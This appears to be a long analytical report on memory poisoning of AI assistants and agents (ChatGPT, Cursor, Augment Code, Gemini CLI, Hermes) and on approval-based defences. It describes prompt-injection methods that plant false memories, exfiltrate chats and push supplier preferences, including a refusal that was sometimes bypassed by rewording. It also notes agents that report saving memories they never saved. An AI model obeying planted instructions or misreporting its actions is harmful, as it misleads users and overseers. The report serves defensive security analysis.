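Rehberger tested ChatGPT's memory about three months after OpenAI began trialling it. In his blog post *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (Embrace The Red, 2024), he describes three ways for outside text to reach the memory tool. One was a document in a connected Google Drive account. When the user referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT followed the instructions inside it and saved each bullet point as a separate memory. Another was an uploaded image.

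Planting memories through web pages was harder, because ChatGPT initially refused to use its memory tool after reading one. Rehberger got around the refusal some of the time, and concluded that the protection probably depended on the model's judgment. Changing the wording would not have bypassed a fixed rule in the software, such as one that switches off the memory tool once outside text has entered the chat.

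He could create dozens of entries at once, and outside text could also delete everything ChatGPT had stored. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) quotes an account of some of his entries, in which the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat.

Those entries were jokes, but a memory can also hold an instruction. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. The user had to open a malicious page or document only once for ChatGPT to store an instruction to send its conversations to an outside server. The app then sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies in every new chat, with nothing visible on the screen. Closing the page didn't stop this, because ChatGPT now read the instruction from its memory.

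### OpenAI's response and later changes

Rehberger reported the false memories in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that it was a security problem because outsiders could add to and delete a user's stored data. The label affects the remedy. A company that sees a model-safety problem will mainly train the model to refuse outsiders' instructions, which makes attacks succeed less often but may not stop them all. Treating it as a security vulnerability suggests adding a rule that the software enforces even when the model follows those instructions.

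In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration of the attack that stole messages, and in September OpenAI fixed the Mac app. The fix blocked the route used to send the data out, which Rehberger had first reported in April 2023 and OpenAI had already partly blocked in the web version. It did not prevent the memory writes. Rehberger wrote at the time that a website or untrusted document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories, and Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025) reports that this was still possible the following May.

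Outsiders could also plant false memories through links. A web address can open ChatGPT with a prompt already in the message box, and in early 2025 ChatGPT submitted such prompts as soon as the page loaded. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), an advisory from a security company, explains that the prompt could include a request to save something to memory. OpenAI told Tenable in July 2025 that it had added protection against automatic submission. This attack also defeats the check suggested earlier for the breakfast example, that a request to remember something must come from the user's own message, because ChatGPT receives the outsider's prompt as the user's message.

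According to *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. Rehberger had found this kind of firm limit missing. But Radware found that a file shared with ChatGPT could still add, change or delete memories. In one demonstration, a file altered a user's stored medical history, which led to misleading medical advice. Radware dates OpenAI's fix to 16 December 2025 but doesn't say whether it stops files from writing memories or only closes another part of the attack. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* had also listed seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to make an attack persist.

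To defend against prompt injection, OpenAI says it trains its models to resist injected instructions, runs automated monitors that it can update quickly, and asks users to approve certain links. People who face advanced threats can also turn on Lockdown Mode, which disables or limits tools that an attacker could use to extract data, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Like the 2024 fix, this mode mainly guards against data theft. It may not stop a planted supplier preference, which sends no data out.

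ChatGPT's memory has begun to draw on users' emails, but OpenAI's help page does not explain how ChatGPT separates a user's own statements from those of people who email the user.

Results from 2026 vary widely on how easily false memories can be planted. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) paired documents with false statements about a user and ran an automated search for wording that would make assistants save the statements. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of these false memories and Kimi-K2.6 stored 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, with only 15 successful attacks on a set of 200 samples about agents' actions. In *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), outside content rarely made the coding agents Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files.

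Gadgil and colleagues made only preliminary attempts to get outside text into memory, so a determined attacker might do better. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised their attack, but they tested it in an environment that imitated the assistants' memory tools, and the monitors in the real ChatGPT might have blocked some of it.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Companies have since tried to profit from weaknesses similar to the one Rehberger demonstrated. Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts (over 50, according to its report's summary) designed to influence assistants' memories for promotional purposes. They came from the 31 companies mentioned earlier, in 14 industries. One company was a security vendor, and several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites.

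The links typically sat behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy. Website owners can add these buttons with ready-made tools, which are marketed as helping sites "build presence in AI memory".

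Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories, so its figures show that dozens of companies consider the technique worth trying, but not how many people have a planted memory. Microsoft found that success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its sample came from email, so it also missed any button whose link nobody emailed.

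Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. It strongly recommends the one named in the hidden instruction, and their company signs a contract worth millions.

### Five premises for approval as a defence

An assistant that held every proposed memory until the user approved it would stop a planted memory if five premises were true. The table shows whether each premise holds for Rehberger's joke about the user's age and for a supplier preference that a company might plant.

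| Premise | "The user is 102 years old" | "The user prefers this supplier" |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks before the entry takes effect | A late question does little harm | A late question may come after an order |
| The user sees the exact text | "Save your age?" would hide the mistake | "Save a purchasing preference?" would hide the supplier's name |
| The user can tell that the entry is false or came from someone else | Immediately | Perhaps not, especially if they already buy from the supplier |
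| The user pays attention | A glance is enough | They have to stop and think about where the idea came from |
| The user is the one who answers | The absurd wording gives no protection | The plausible wording makes no difference either |

The application itself must hold each proposed memory until the user approves it, because hidden text could cause the model to skip the request. This must apply to every way of writing to memory. An approval box in the chat does not help if a background process can write to memory later, or if the agent can edit its memory file with the same commands it uses for other files.

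Users can also bypass the approval step themselves. Gadgil and colleagues note that people often copy instruction files for coding agents from public repositories. Someone who does this adopts every line in the file, including any malicious ones, without the agent asking for approval.

Showing the exact text is harder for a large batch of memories than for one short entry. A user who opens one document and then faces forty drafts may approve them all together. Rehberger recommended limiting how many memories ChatGPT could add at once, which would make a batch easier to read and limit the damage from a careless approval. The text must also stay the same after approval, which background synthesis does not guarantee.

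The argument is weakest where it relies on the user to recognise a planted entry. Users know their own age, so they would spot 102 as wrong at once, but a preference is much harder to check. Someone who has just read a supplier's brochure with the agent's help may well like the supplier. The entry may then be false only in that they never expressed the preference, and they may assume that the agent picked it up from something they said.

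Some AI models have similar difficulty. Gadgil and colleagues placed malicious instructions directly in agents' memory files and ran each test ten times. GPT-5.5 never exposed the user's private security key, but in all ten trials it followed a rule to recommend a particular credit card. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the card rule is harder to detect because it resembles a real preference.

Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the card rule in those trials. In one explanation, it noted that the rule contradicted an instruction to stay neutral about brands and was in a file where it did not belong. A model's explanation may not reflect the real cause of its behaviour, but both details are useful clues, and a user who sees only one line in an approval box has neither of them. Showing the source would help, because a label such as "From a supplier's web page" would probably make many people hesitate.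 A later section covers rules that use the source to decide when to ask for approval.

An entry can also look correct when the user reads it and cause harm later. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who puts a payment instruction in a PDF about a new supplier. According to the PDF, the instruction applies only until 30 June. The agent omits this date when it stores the instruction, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. As with the dairy entry, a user who read the stored instruction on 30 May might have seen nothing wrong with it.

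Reading each entry carefully may not catch harm that comes from a combination of entries. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that a check made when a record is written can't take into account which other records the agent will later retrieve with it. The paper concerns automated checks, but a person who approves memories one at a time faces the same limit. For example, one entry might state that invoices from a certain firm need no second check, and another, a week later, might give the firm's new bank account.

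Automated filters cannot simply take over this work. Dash and colleagues' study of memory poisoning found that existing defences against prompt injection can catch explicit instructions but miss planted text that reads like an ordinary fact. Planted text also enters memory more easily when it fits the task. In *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two agents given a planted rule to promote a certain option kept the rule 25 to 30 percentage points more often when the option was highly relevant to the user's request. Filters will therefore tend to remove the crude entries and leave the plausible ones, which are also the hardest for a user to judge.

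Even a user who could spot the supplier entry has to read it first. If one of the roughly 32 entries per person in the audit had been planted, someone who approved them all unread would admit a planted entry only once, and could easily conclude that reading them was a waste of effort. The research on repeated permission requests, covered in a later section, therefore matters for security as well as convenience.

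The approval also has to come from the user. An assistant can mistake the user's answer to something else for consent to a memory write. This can happen whatever the entry says, so even the claim that the user is 102 could be saved. A button next to the exact text, controlled by the application rather than the model, is safer than a "yes" in the chat.

### Repair after a save notice

A save notice lets the user repair memory after the write but not prevent it. In 2024 Rehberger called the "Memory updated" message the main sign that something unwanted might have happened, and he advised users to click on it and inspect the change. Like approval, a notice relies on the user to pay attention and recognise the problem, but with a notice the planted memory stays in use if the user does nothing, as in the breakfast example.

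A notice works almost as well as approval against the age entry, because the user sees the mistake and deletes it after at most an odd answer or two. The delay matters much more with the spyware entry, because deleting the memory would not bring back messages that the app had already sent. Deletion works for the supplier preference as long as the user does it before the agent places an order.

A user who misses the notice may get no other warning. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an outside note leads an agent to name the wrong firm as the recipient of a travel reimbursement. The expense summary is complete and looks normal apart from the name. Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on many such tasks. In about 56% of the cases where an agent had kept a planted rule from outside content, it followed the rule, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour.

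The 56% figure excludes cases in which the agent never stored the rule. The agents were also explicitly asked to adopt a working convention, which made storage more likely, so the figure does not estimate how often such attacks succeed overall. But it is good evidence that people cannot count on noticing a planted memory from its effects. The effects can also last. In a separate test of Claude Code running on GPT-5, stored rules steered 70% of decisions in the next session and 60% after four unrelated sessions.

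Agents don't reliably remove planted memories themselves. In the *MemSecBench* tests, Chen and colleagues asked agents with planted memories, in general terms, to clean up, without identifying the bad entry. In only 56.1% of cases did the agents remove or neutralise the planted content and keep all the legitimate memories they were supposed to keep. A user who deletes an entry by hand can avoid losing the others, but has to know which one to delete. A notice that shows the exact text with an undo button makes this easy if the user reads it before it disappears.

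An approval requirement can also delay the removal of a false memory. When Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the planted credit-card rule, it ignored the rule but generally left the deletion to the user. The rule was still in the file at the end of nine out of ten repeated tests, and a less resistant model could have followed it. Letting agents delete memories without asking would create a different risk, since Rehberger had used outside text to make ChatGPT erase everything it had stored. An agent could instead stop using a suspicious entry immediately and set it aside until the user decides whether to delete it.

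## Cursor: approval added, then the memory feature withdrawn

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can write and run software. In June 2025 it began saving memories automatically, and in July it started asking users to approve some of them. In November the company withdrew the feature and told users to move their memories into rules, instructions that users write and keep themselves. It gave no reason, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that approval failed. Users' complaints are more informative, because most concern problems that approval could not have fixed.

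### A second model watching the conversation

Cursor 1.0, released on 4 June 2025, introduced Memories as a beta feature that users had to switch on in the settings (*Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*). Each user had a separate set of memories for each project.

Cursor's documentation called memories "automatically generated rules" and described two ways of creating them. A "sidecar" model, separate from the agent the user was talking to, read the conversation and extracted memories in the background. The agent could also write a memory when the user asked or when it found information that seemed important for later sessions.

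Before everyone had access to the feature, users were already objecting to where Cursor stored memories. In *0.51*, a thread on Cursor's forum named after an early version, one user assumed that memories stayed on their own computer. A staff member explained that the memories and their search index were on Cursor's servers, because the software might have to find a few relevant memories among hundreds for each prompt. Cursor could index users' code without storing the code itself, but it did store memories, so they didn't work in privacy mode. Some users replied that their confidentiality agreements ruled the feature out. Another pointed out that new users would have few memories, so the search could run on their own machines at first.

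Approval would not have helped these people, because even an accurate entry can break a contract that forbids storing a client's information on another company's servers.

### Approval for background entries

Version 1.2 made Memories generally available on 3 July 2025. Cursor's *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab* announced better memory generation, a more polished interface and user approvals for "background-generated memories to preserve trust".

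Cursor didn't elaborate, but it makes sense to ask about background entries first. Someone who tells the agent to remember that commands must run in Docker, which keeps programs in an isolated environment, expects an entry and knows roughly what it should contain. But a model processing the conversation could also turn a passing remark like "skip the tests this time" into "User prefers to skip tests", when the user didn't expect a lasting note. The agent might then leave later code untested.

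Entries that the agent wrote itself probably took effect without approval, but the evidence is not conclusive. Cursor's announcement mentioned approval only for background entries. In late July a staff member told a user that asking the agent to remember something would bring up a notification, but didn't say whether the user would have to approve the entry or would only be told it was saved. In *Memories not showing*, a forum thread from November, another user told the agent to remember something and then clicked a "View Memories" link that appeared when it created the entry. The link seems more like part of a save notice than a request for approval.

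Skipping approval is reasonable when the user has just asked for the entry. But the agent could also save something without being asked, which might surprise the user as much as anything the sidecar produced. If approval covered only background entries, it depended on which model had written the entry rather than on whether the user had asked for it. This could also have allowed planted memories to be saved without approval.

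### Why one user stopped accepting memories

Some users never saw an approval request. Four weeks after Cursor added approvals, organic_battery reported in *Unable to view or manage memories and no notifications* that the memory list was empty and no notices had appeared, despite long sessions with the agent. This user had relied on the notices in Windsurf, a rival editor, as reminders to update a project's documentation whenever the AI learned something. Staff replied that Cursor did show alerts. Both accounts could be true, because Cursor would have shown no alerts if its models had proposed no memories, but the user had no way to distinguish that from a fault.

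The most detailed account of the approval step is *"Saved Memories" in Cursor and their viability?*, by a programmer who worked on three computers. Small notifications in the lower left corner let them choose whether to keep a memory. They liked the idea and accepted several dozen. Then the agent began to behave differently on two of the machines. Only the first four or five memories accepted on one computer appeared on the other, although staff had told organic_battery that memories synced automatically.

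The programmer found no export button, so they copied the entries out by hand. Cursor also had no button for adding them on the other machine, and asking the agent to save them was unreliable because it sometimes reported success when it had saved nothing. Approval let this user reject proposed memories, but they had no dependable way to add what the models had missed.

The programmer eventually stopped accepting memories, though Cursor kept proposing them. They wanted memories that followed them between computers, and they wanted to know whether a memory or a rule would take precedence if the two conflicted. This is the closest example in these threads of a user rejecting approval, but the reasons had little to do with being asked, and the programmer didn't complain that the questions came too often or that the entries were false.

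### Removed, or only hidden

Cursor released version 2.1 in November 2025. Its *Improved Plan Mode, AI Code Review in Editor, and Instant Grep* lists the removal of custom modes, a way of configuring the agent for different kinds of work, but does not mention Memories. Users learned that Memories was gone when their entries disappeared from the settings. In *Are my memories gone?*, one user described creating a memory every time the AI made a mistake and considered the collection a competitive advantage.

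Staff told this user that Cursor had intentionally removed the feature and explained how to export the memories to a file and add its contents to the rules. The export worked, and the user concluded that memories had been almost the same as rule files. Someone on a slightly later version couldn't find the export command. Several people reinstalled version 2.0.77 to get their entries back.

Other staff replies suggest that Cursor didn't remove the feature completely. Around the new year, a user in *Can't clear memories* wanted to start fresh, but their agent still reported 32 memories. Staff answered that Cursor had removed the feature but that it "still works, just without a UI". In January 2026, a staff member wrote in *Memory tool dissapeared* that the feature "hasn't been removed" and that users could still ask the agent to remember something or to delete all memories. The user who started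 the thread replied angrily that the agent had no such tool.

Cursor had most likely removed some parts of the system and left others running. Old entries still reached the model. In *Possible bug*, another user's agent described receiving a long list of memories with every prompt, along with an instruction to use an update tool that it didn't have. An agent can be wrong about its own tools, so better evidence comes from a user whose agent could list the old memories but not delete them. That user went back to version 2.0.77, which still had the management screen, and reported that this solved the problem.

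Saving had begun to fail before the removal. *Agents have lost access to memory capability* includes an error message from version 2.0.77 showing that the software could not find the memory tool. The agent could still read old entries. Staff called the failure a known recurring issue.

So a user could have approved a memory in August and found in January that it still affected the agent, with no ordinary way to see or delete it. Cursor had removed the list of memories while the agent could still read them. Approving an entry when the software proposes it doesn't mean agreeing to keep it indefinitely, so an approval system also needs a list that stays available for as long as the agent can read the entries.

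### What the withdrawal can prove

A user in *Custom modes and memories gone in 2.1* asked what had happened to both features. Staff replied about custom modes but didn't address Memories. No reason for the withdrawal appears in the release notes or in the staff replies in these threads.

Cursor may have withdrawn the feature for several reasons. Memories overlapped with rules, the saving tool kept breaking, and storage on Cursor's servers excluded some business users. Users may also have ignored or disliked the approval notices. But if the notices had been the only problem, Cursor could have dropped them and saved memories automatically, as it had in June. Instead, it also withdrew the screen where users managed memories they had asked for.

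To show whether approval worked, Cursor would have to release figures such as how many proposals users accepted, how many they left unanswered, and how many false memories they approved. A drop in complaints after July would be weak evidence, because version 1.2 added approval and improved memory generation at the same time.

### Later products that save without asking

Cursor returned to automatic memory within months, in a different kind of product. On 5 March 2026 it launched automations, agents that run on a schedule or in response to an event such as a Slack message and can keep notes from one run to the next. According to Cursor's help page *Automations*, this memory is on by default, and users can view, edit and delete the notes. The page describes no approval step, but it warns that untrusted input may lead to "misleading or malicious memories" that affect later runs.

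Automations often run when nobody is there to answer a confirmation prompt, but Cursor could still have used staged memory, which holds drafts until someone reviews them. The wait seems worthwhile for an automation that reads messages or code comments from strangers, but much less so for one that summarises a team's own changes every Friday.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* says paid Cursor plans now include Grok Bot, a general work assistant that runs in Cursor's cloud. A Bot decides what to keep and "doesn't ask first", according to xAI's *Create and manage Bots*. It often mentions a save in its reply, but not always. Personal Bots have no memory screen, so users have to ask the Bot what it remembers.

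One part of Grok Bot still requires approval. When a Bot shared by a whole team learns something from a teammate, the Bot's owner or a manager must approve it. This makes sense because the entry will affect people who weren't in the conversation. However, the manager may be better at judging whether a rule suits the team than whether a fact is true.

These later choices could mean that the company decided approval wasn't worth the trouble for individual users. But they are weak evidence about the 2025 feature, because Grok Bot does a different job and automations often have no user present to ask.

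### Rules as the alternative

Cursor has two main kinds of rules. Staff explain in *All my rules were deleted* that project rules are files inside the project, so a team can track changes to them with Git. User rules apply across projects. Cursor stores them in its database and has no built-in way to export them.

Project rules would have solved most of the problems of the programmer who used three computers. Rules are files that can be moved between machines and shared with teammates, and a rule can apply to only one folder. Git also shows who changed a line and its previous wording, a history that an approval notice doesn't provide once the user has clicked it. The programmer turned the old memories into rules, but then had to decide when each one should apply. Attaching all of them to every request gave the agent a lot of text that was irrelevant to many tasks.

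Moving to rules also gave people a reason to reread the memories they had accepted. One user in the thread about the missing memory tool transferred only the ones they still wanted. This review was arguably better than the original approval, because the user had by then seen how the agent behaved with those memories.

Even a carefully written rule can fail. *Memories don't work* describes an agent that repeatedly ignored a stored memory about running commands in Docker. Another user replied that the agent also ignored rule files, and had tried to run a forbidden command even though the rule was always attached. User rules can also persist after the screen that displays them is gone. The user still receiving invisible memories in January believed that the agent was also following old user rules, and staff confirmed that old rules could remain after an upgrade.

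A person may not have written every line in a rule file, either. Cursor's *Agent Security* says that agents can change project files without approval, except for configuration files, but doesn't specify whether rule files count as configuration. A team that relies on rules to keep out planted instructions should therefore check changes to those files as carefully as changes to the code. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* recommends enforcing important limits, such as never contacting a customer without permission, through approvals and automatic review of the agent's actions instead of relying on memory alone.

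Rules work well when the user already knows what the agent needs to be told. A programmer who has just watched the agent run the wrong command can write the correction in a sentence. The user who made a memory after every mistake was in effect already writing rules, and lost little by switching. Rules are much less useful for habits that users don't notice, such as always renaming the agent's variables in the same way. A model could detect that pattern and draft an entry for the user to accept or reject. Other coding tools, including Augment Code, Gemini CLI and Hermes Agent, hold proposed memories for review.

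## Augment Code, Gemini CLI and Hermes Agent: memories held until approved

Augment Code, Gemini CLI and Hermes Agent can all hold a proposed memory until the user approves it, but they ask at different times. Augment Code shows the draft just after the exchange that produced it. Gemini CLI prepares its drafts hours later or the next day. If the user turns approval on, Hermes Agent asks immediately in some places and queues drafts for later review in others. The timing affects how soon the agent can use a lesson and how well the user remembers where it came from. In all three, drafts are of no use if nobody reviews them, and approving them unread removes the protection that review provides.

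### Augment Code: a draft after a turn

Augment Code makes an AI coding agent that runs inside editors such as VS Code. The agent originally saved memories automatically, and users could check them only by opening the raw memory file. Users and the company's own teams complained that unnecessary entries were piling up and that they had no control over them. In response, the company released Memory Review in September 2025.

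Augment Code says its agent drafts a memory when it finds something that seems worth keeping, such as a long-term goal or a decision made while fixing a bug. The summary at the end of the turn then includes a "1 Pending Memory" button, which opens a review screen inside the chat where the user can approve, edit or discard the draft. Users can also ignore the button and keep working. The company found that showing people the drafts without disrupting their work was harder than generating them.

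Correcting the agent can also produce a draft. *Agent Memory vs. Context Engineering*, a guide published by Augment Code (Hingel, 2026), explains that each entry has a label showing whether the agent proposed it unprompted or in response to a correction. People usually know what they have just corrected, so the label lets them check those drafts quickly and spend more time on the others.

Hingel argues for approval mainly on grounds of quality. Without review, she says, outdated assumptions build up and the agent applies them with apparent confidence. She gives no measurements, but errors persisted in the *MemDoctor* experiment, which supports her concern.

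Approving a memory saves it only for one developer's workspace. The developer can later turn it into a team-wide rule in a version-controlled file, so colleagues can see the change.

### Gemini CLI: an inbox filled from old sessions

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature of the agent that is off by default. The feature is a form of background synthesis, but its results have no effect until the user approves them.

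When the user starts a session, a background process looks through the saved transcripts of earlier sessions. It considers only those that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. A model reads the ones that look promising, searching for lasting facts, preferences and repeated procedures. By default, it proposes nothing unless the evidence is strong, so many runs produce no drafts.

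The model writes each proposed memory change as a diff, which shows line by line the text it would add or remove. A diff might delete "Install packages with npm" and insert "Install packages with pnpm". The diffs go into an inbox, and Gemini CLI tells the user how many are waiting. The user types "/memory inbox" to open it, then applies or dismisses each change.

The background process cannot edit the active memory files, and the software restricts which files an approved diff can change. Rehberger found in 2024 that ChatGPT lacked a firm limit of this kind. An approved diff cannot change a project's shared instruction file, so approving a bad draft does not affect the instructions that teammates use. It can change the user's personal file, which applies to every project. A preference that suits one project may be wrong for the rest, so drafts that change the personal file deserve closer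 review.

When the user explicitly asks the agent to remember something, the agent can write it directly to the memory file instead of sending it to the inbox. This is convenient, but the user may not see the wording before it is saved.

Approval also doesn't control what the model reads. Gemini CLI may send excerpts from old transcripts to the model while preparing drafts, before the user has approved anything. Google instructs the model to remove passwords and other secrets from what it writes, but the model has still read any excerpts it was sent, even if the user dismisses the draft.

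### Hermes Agent: an optional approval setting

Hermes Agent, a general-purpose personal agent from Nous Research, appeared in February 2026, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*. People can use it from the command line or through messaging apps such as Telegram. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* explains that the agent keeps two small files, one for its own working notes and one about the user. By default, it adds to both without asking, either during the conversation or in a background review after a turn. After a background save, the chat shows "Memory updated", and users can choose to see a preview of the change or turn the notice off.

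Users who want to approve entries before Hermes saves them can set write_approval to true. On the command line, Hermes then shows each entry in full and asks for confirmation. It cannot prompt for entries from scripts, messaging apps or the background review, so it stages them for later approval. The command "/memory pending" lists the staged entries and tags the automatic ones. The user can approve or reject entries individually or all at once.

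Nous Research presents this setting as the answer to complaints that the agent saved a wrong assumption about the user. It also applies to explicit requests, so someone who asks Hermes over Telegram to remember that they change their API key every month still has to approve the entry. This extra step lets them check the wording.

Even with write_approval off, Hermes stages for approval any edits or deletions that the background review proposes for existing entries, while new entries take effect immediately. Nous Research doesn't explain the difference, but it makes some sense, because a user can delete a bad new entry but may not remember to restore one that was wrongly deleted.

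Under this default, if a user never opens the pending list, the background review can keep adding entries while its corrections to old ones wait for approval. If the review found in April that the user was eating cheese again, it could save that fact but would have to leave "User does not eat dairy" in place. The agent can still correct entries during a conversation.

Hermes also makes sure that an approved edit applies to the entry the user saw, a guarantee that ChatGPT's background synthesis does not provide. Each draft edit records the full text of its target. If that text has changed by the time the user approves the edit, Hermes does not apply it.

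### How soon the agent can use a lesson

The table compares the three systems, with write_approval turned on in Hermes.

| | Augment Code | Gemini CLI | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user can review a draft | After the turn that produced it | After a later background run | Immediately on the command line; otherwise from the pending list |
| Whether work stops | No | No | Only on the command line |
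| Whether the user can edit the draft | Yes | The listed options are apply and dismiss | The listed options are approve and reject |
| What happens to an unanswered draft | The agent does not save it | It stays in the inbox | It stays on the pending list |

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to install packages with pnpm instead of npm, but doesn't ask it to remember this. Augment Code could show a draft memory at the end of the turn, which the programmer could approve in a few seconds.

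With Gemini CLI, a session that ends at 5 p.m. on Monday becomes eligible for Auto Memory's scan at 8 p.m., but the scan doesn't run until the programmer starts another session. The draft would probably appear on Tuesday morning, and the agent might use npm again before the programmer applied the draft. If Monday's session had contained only six messages, Auto Memory would have skipped it.

With Hermes on the command line, the programmer would have to answer right away, but Hermes wouldn't load the new entry until the next session because it reads its memory files only when a session begins. For the rest of Monday's session, it would rely on the conversation, which still contains the correction.

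Approval can therefore cause less delay than it seems to. A Hermes user who reviews the pending entries before starting the next session loses nothing by waiting. On Telegram, however, a session can last for weeks unless the user starts a new one with "/new". An approved entry may go unused during that time, and the user could easily blame the approval step for the delay.

### Reviewing immediately or in batches

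Augment Code has advised users in two ways about when to review drafts. *Agent Memory Review* (2025) recommends reviewing them in real time to catch bad entries early. Hingel recommends reviewing all the drafts together at the end of the session, while the details are still fresh. Memory Review allows both, because drafts can wait while the user works.

The end of a session is often the better time to review drafts, because decisions change during the work. Hingel gives the example of a team that tried Redis Streams for passing messages between programs and then switched to NATS. A developer who reviewed every draft immediately might approve "This project uses Redis Streams" in the morning and have to correct it in the afternoon. Waiting until the end of the day would let the developer discard that draft and save the decision to use NATS, along with the reason.

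Hingel argues that waiting days to review memories brings a different problem, because people judge them less accurately out of context. She cites no test of this, but it's plausible. Nous Research's examples of useful entries include a note that a server needs port 2222 instead of 22. The person who set up the connection would know that day whether this was permanent or a temporary workaround, but might have to look it up a week later.

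Gemini CLI has some of this delay because its model reads finished sessions, but this gives the model more evidence, such as whether an instruction came up repeatedly or was dropped an hour later. Google warns that the quality of the drafts still depends on whether the model can tell a lasting pattern from a one-off event. The user may be equally unsure when reviewing a draft. A link to the original conversation would help, but Google's documentation doesn't mention one.

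Immediate prompts work best for short, clear entries. Hermes' working notes hold 2,200 characters, typically split among 8 to 15 entries, so each is usually a sentence or two. A user can read one quickly, but the agent chooses when to ask for approval. A later section covers how frequent requests affect people's attention.

### When nobody reviews the drafts

Unanswered drafts have no effect on the agent, which keeps out wrong memories but also useful ones. How much the agent loses depends on whether it can save memories in other ways. In Gemini CLI, the agent can still write a memory directly when the user asks it to remember something. A Hermes user who turns on write_approval, uses only Telegram and never opens the pending list will get no new memories.

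Nous Research's troubleshooting guide lists five reasons why Hermes may have forgotten something by the next session after a user told it to remember. The most common is that the model replied that it had saved the fact but never used the memory tool. The entry may also be staged and awaiting approval, or it may be in another profile. Otherwise, the memory feature may be off, or the current session may have started before the save. All of these look the same in the chat, so an approval step gives the user one more thing to check when memory seems broken.

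Drafts are also easy to overlook in Gemini CLI, which keeps a separate inbox for each project. Drafts from a project the user rarely opens could sit there for months. They remain on disk even if the user turns Auto Memory off.

In Hermes, a correction left waiting for approval can also become unusable. If the entry it was meant to correct changes first, the user has to reject the correction and create it again.

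The simplest way to keep a queue short is to put less in it. Google instructs its model to propose nothing without strong evidence, which in effect raises the importance threshold, τ, from the first section. Users are much more likely to read five good drafts a week carefully than fifty mixed ones, but the inbox will also lack some facts they would have wanted. A cap on pending drafts, like Seeq's, also keeps the queue short, but a full queue may tempt people to approve everything just to make room.

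### Approving everything at once

In Hermes, a user can save every pending entry at once by typing "/memory approve all", and Nous Research's troubleshooting guide suggests doing this after viewing the entries. If the user is looking for one missing fact among 20 drafts, approving them all saves that fact along with 19 entries the user may not have read. Approving the one entry by its ID would be safer.

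Someone who reads five short entries and finds them all correct can reasonably approve them in bulk. But the software cannot distinguish this person from someone who typed the command without reading anything, so approval doesn't show that anyone checked the entries.

Hermes limits some of the damage. When a user approves changes, it lists the full text of every entry it overwrote or removed, which makes a bad deletion easier to repair. It also scans entries for signs of prompt injection and stolen credentials before accepting them. The scan should catch crude attacks even when the user doesn't read the draft, but it probably won't catch a plausible false preference.

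The risk is greater for skills, the longer sets of instructions that Hermes writes for tasks it expects to repeat. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes a separate approval setting for these, also off by default. With it on, Hermes always stages changes to skills, because the files are too long to review in the chat. The pending list shows only a one-line summary of each change, and users have to ask for the full diff. Someone who approves a skill from its summary alone hasn't checked the commands in it.

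For ordinary memories, rereading the whole store may be a realistic alternative to approving each entry. Hermes' two files together hold at most 3,575 characters, roughly 600 words, which take only a few minutes to read. A monthly review could also catch entries that have gone out of date, but a false entry could affect the agent's work for up to a month before the user found it.

### What is known about use

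The announcements and documentation for these three features don't include figures on how many drafts users accept, reject or leave unanswered. An acceptance rate would also be hard to interpret, because if users approved 95% of drafts, the agent might be writing excellent memories or people might be approving them without reading. The number of edits would be more informative, since someone who changes the wording has almost certainly read the draft. Augment Code could collect that figure, because its users can edit drafts before saving them.

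Any figures from Gemini CLI or Hermes would come from people who chose to turn on the feature. These users are probably more willing to review drafts than the average user, so the results might not apply to a product that required every user to approve memories.

Individual users also had little time to try Gemini CLI's Auto Memory inbox, which arrived on 12 May 2026, according to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes*. Just over five weeks later, on 18 June, Gemini CLI stopped serving people on individual, Pro and Ultra plans, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google directed them to its Antigravity products. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise subscriptions kept access, and Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI would also remain available through paid API keys. Google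 made this change to the whole product, so it is not evidence that people disliked the inbox.

Augment Code still updates its editor extensions, and its *What's New* lists releases for them in October and November 2026. But the company handles memory differently in Cosmos, a newer product in which teams use agents called Experts for jobs such as code review. According to Augment Code's *Memory*, Experts based on the company's templates have memory on by default and write clear feedback from people directly to a file. In interactive sessions, an Expert tells the user when it remembers something, so the user can correct or veto it.

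For less reliable information, such as reactions to code reviews, Cosmos can keep a log and save a lesson only once enough evidence has built up, so one irritated comment should not become a standing rule. However, the lesson could still be wrong if a team makes the same mistake many times. Organisations can also share an Expert's memory, so a false entry could affect people who never saw the notice.

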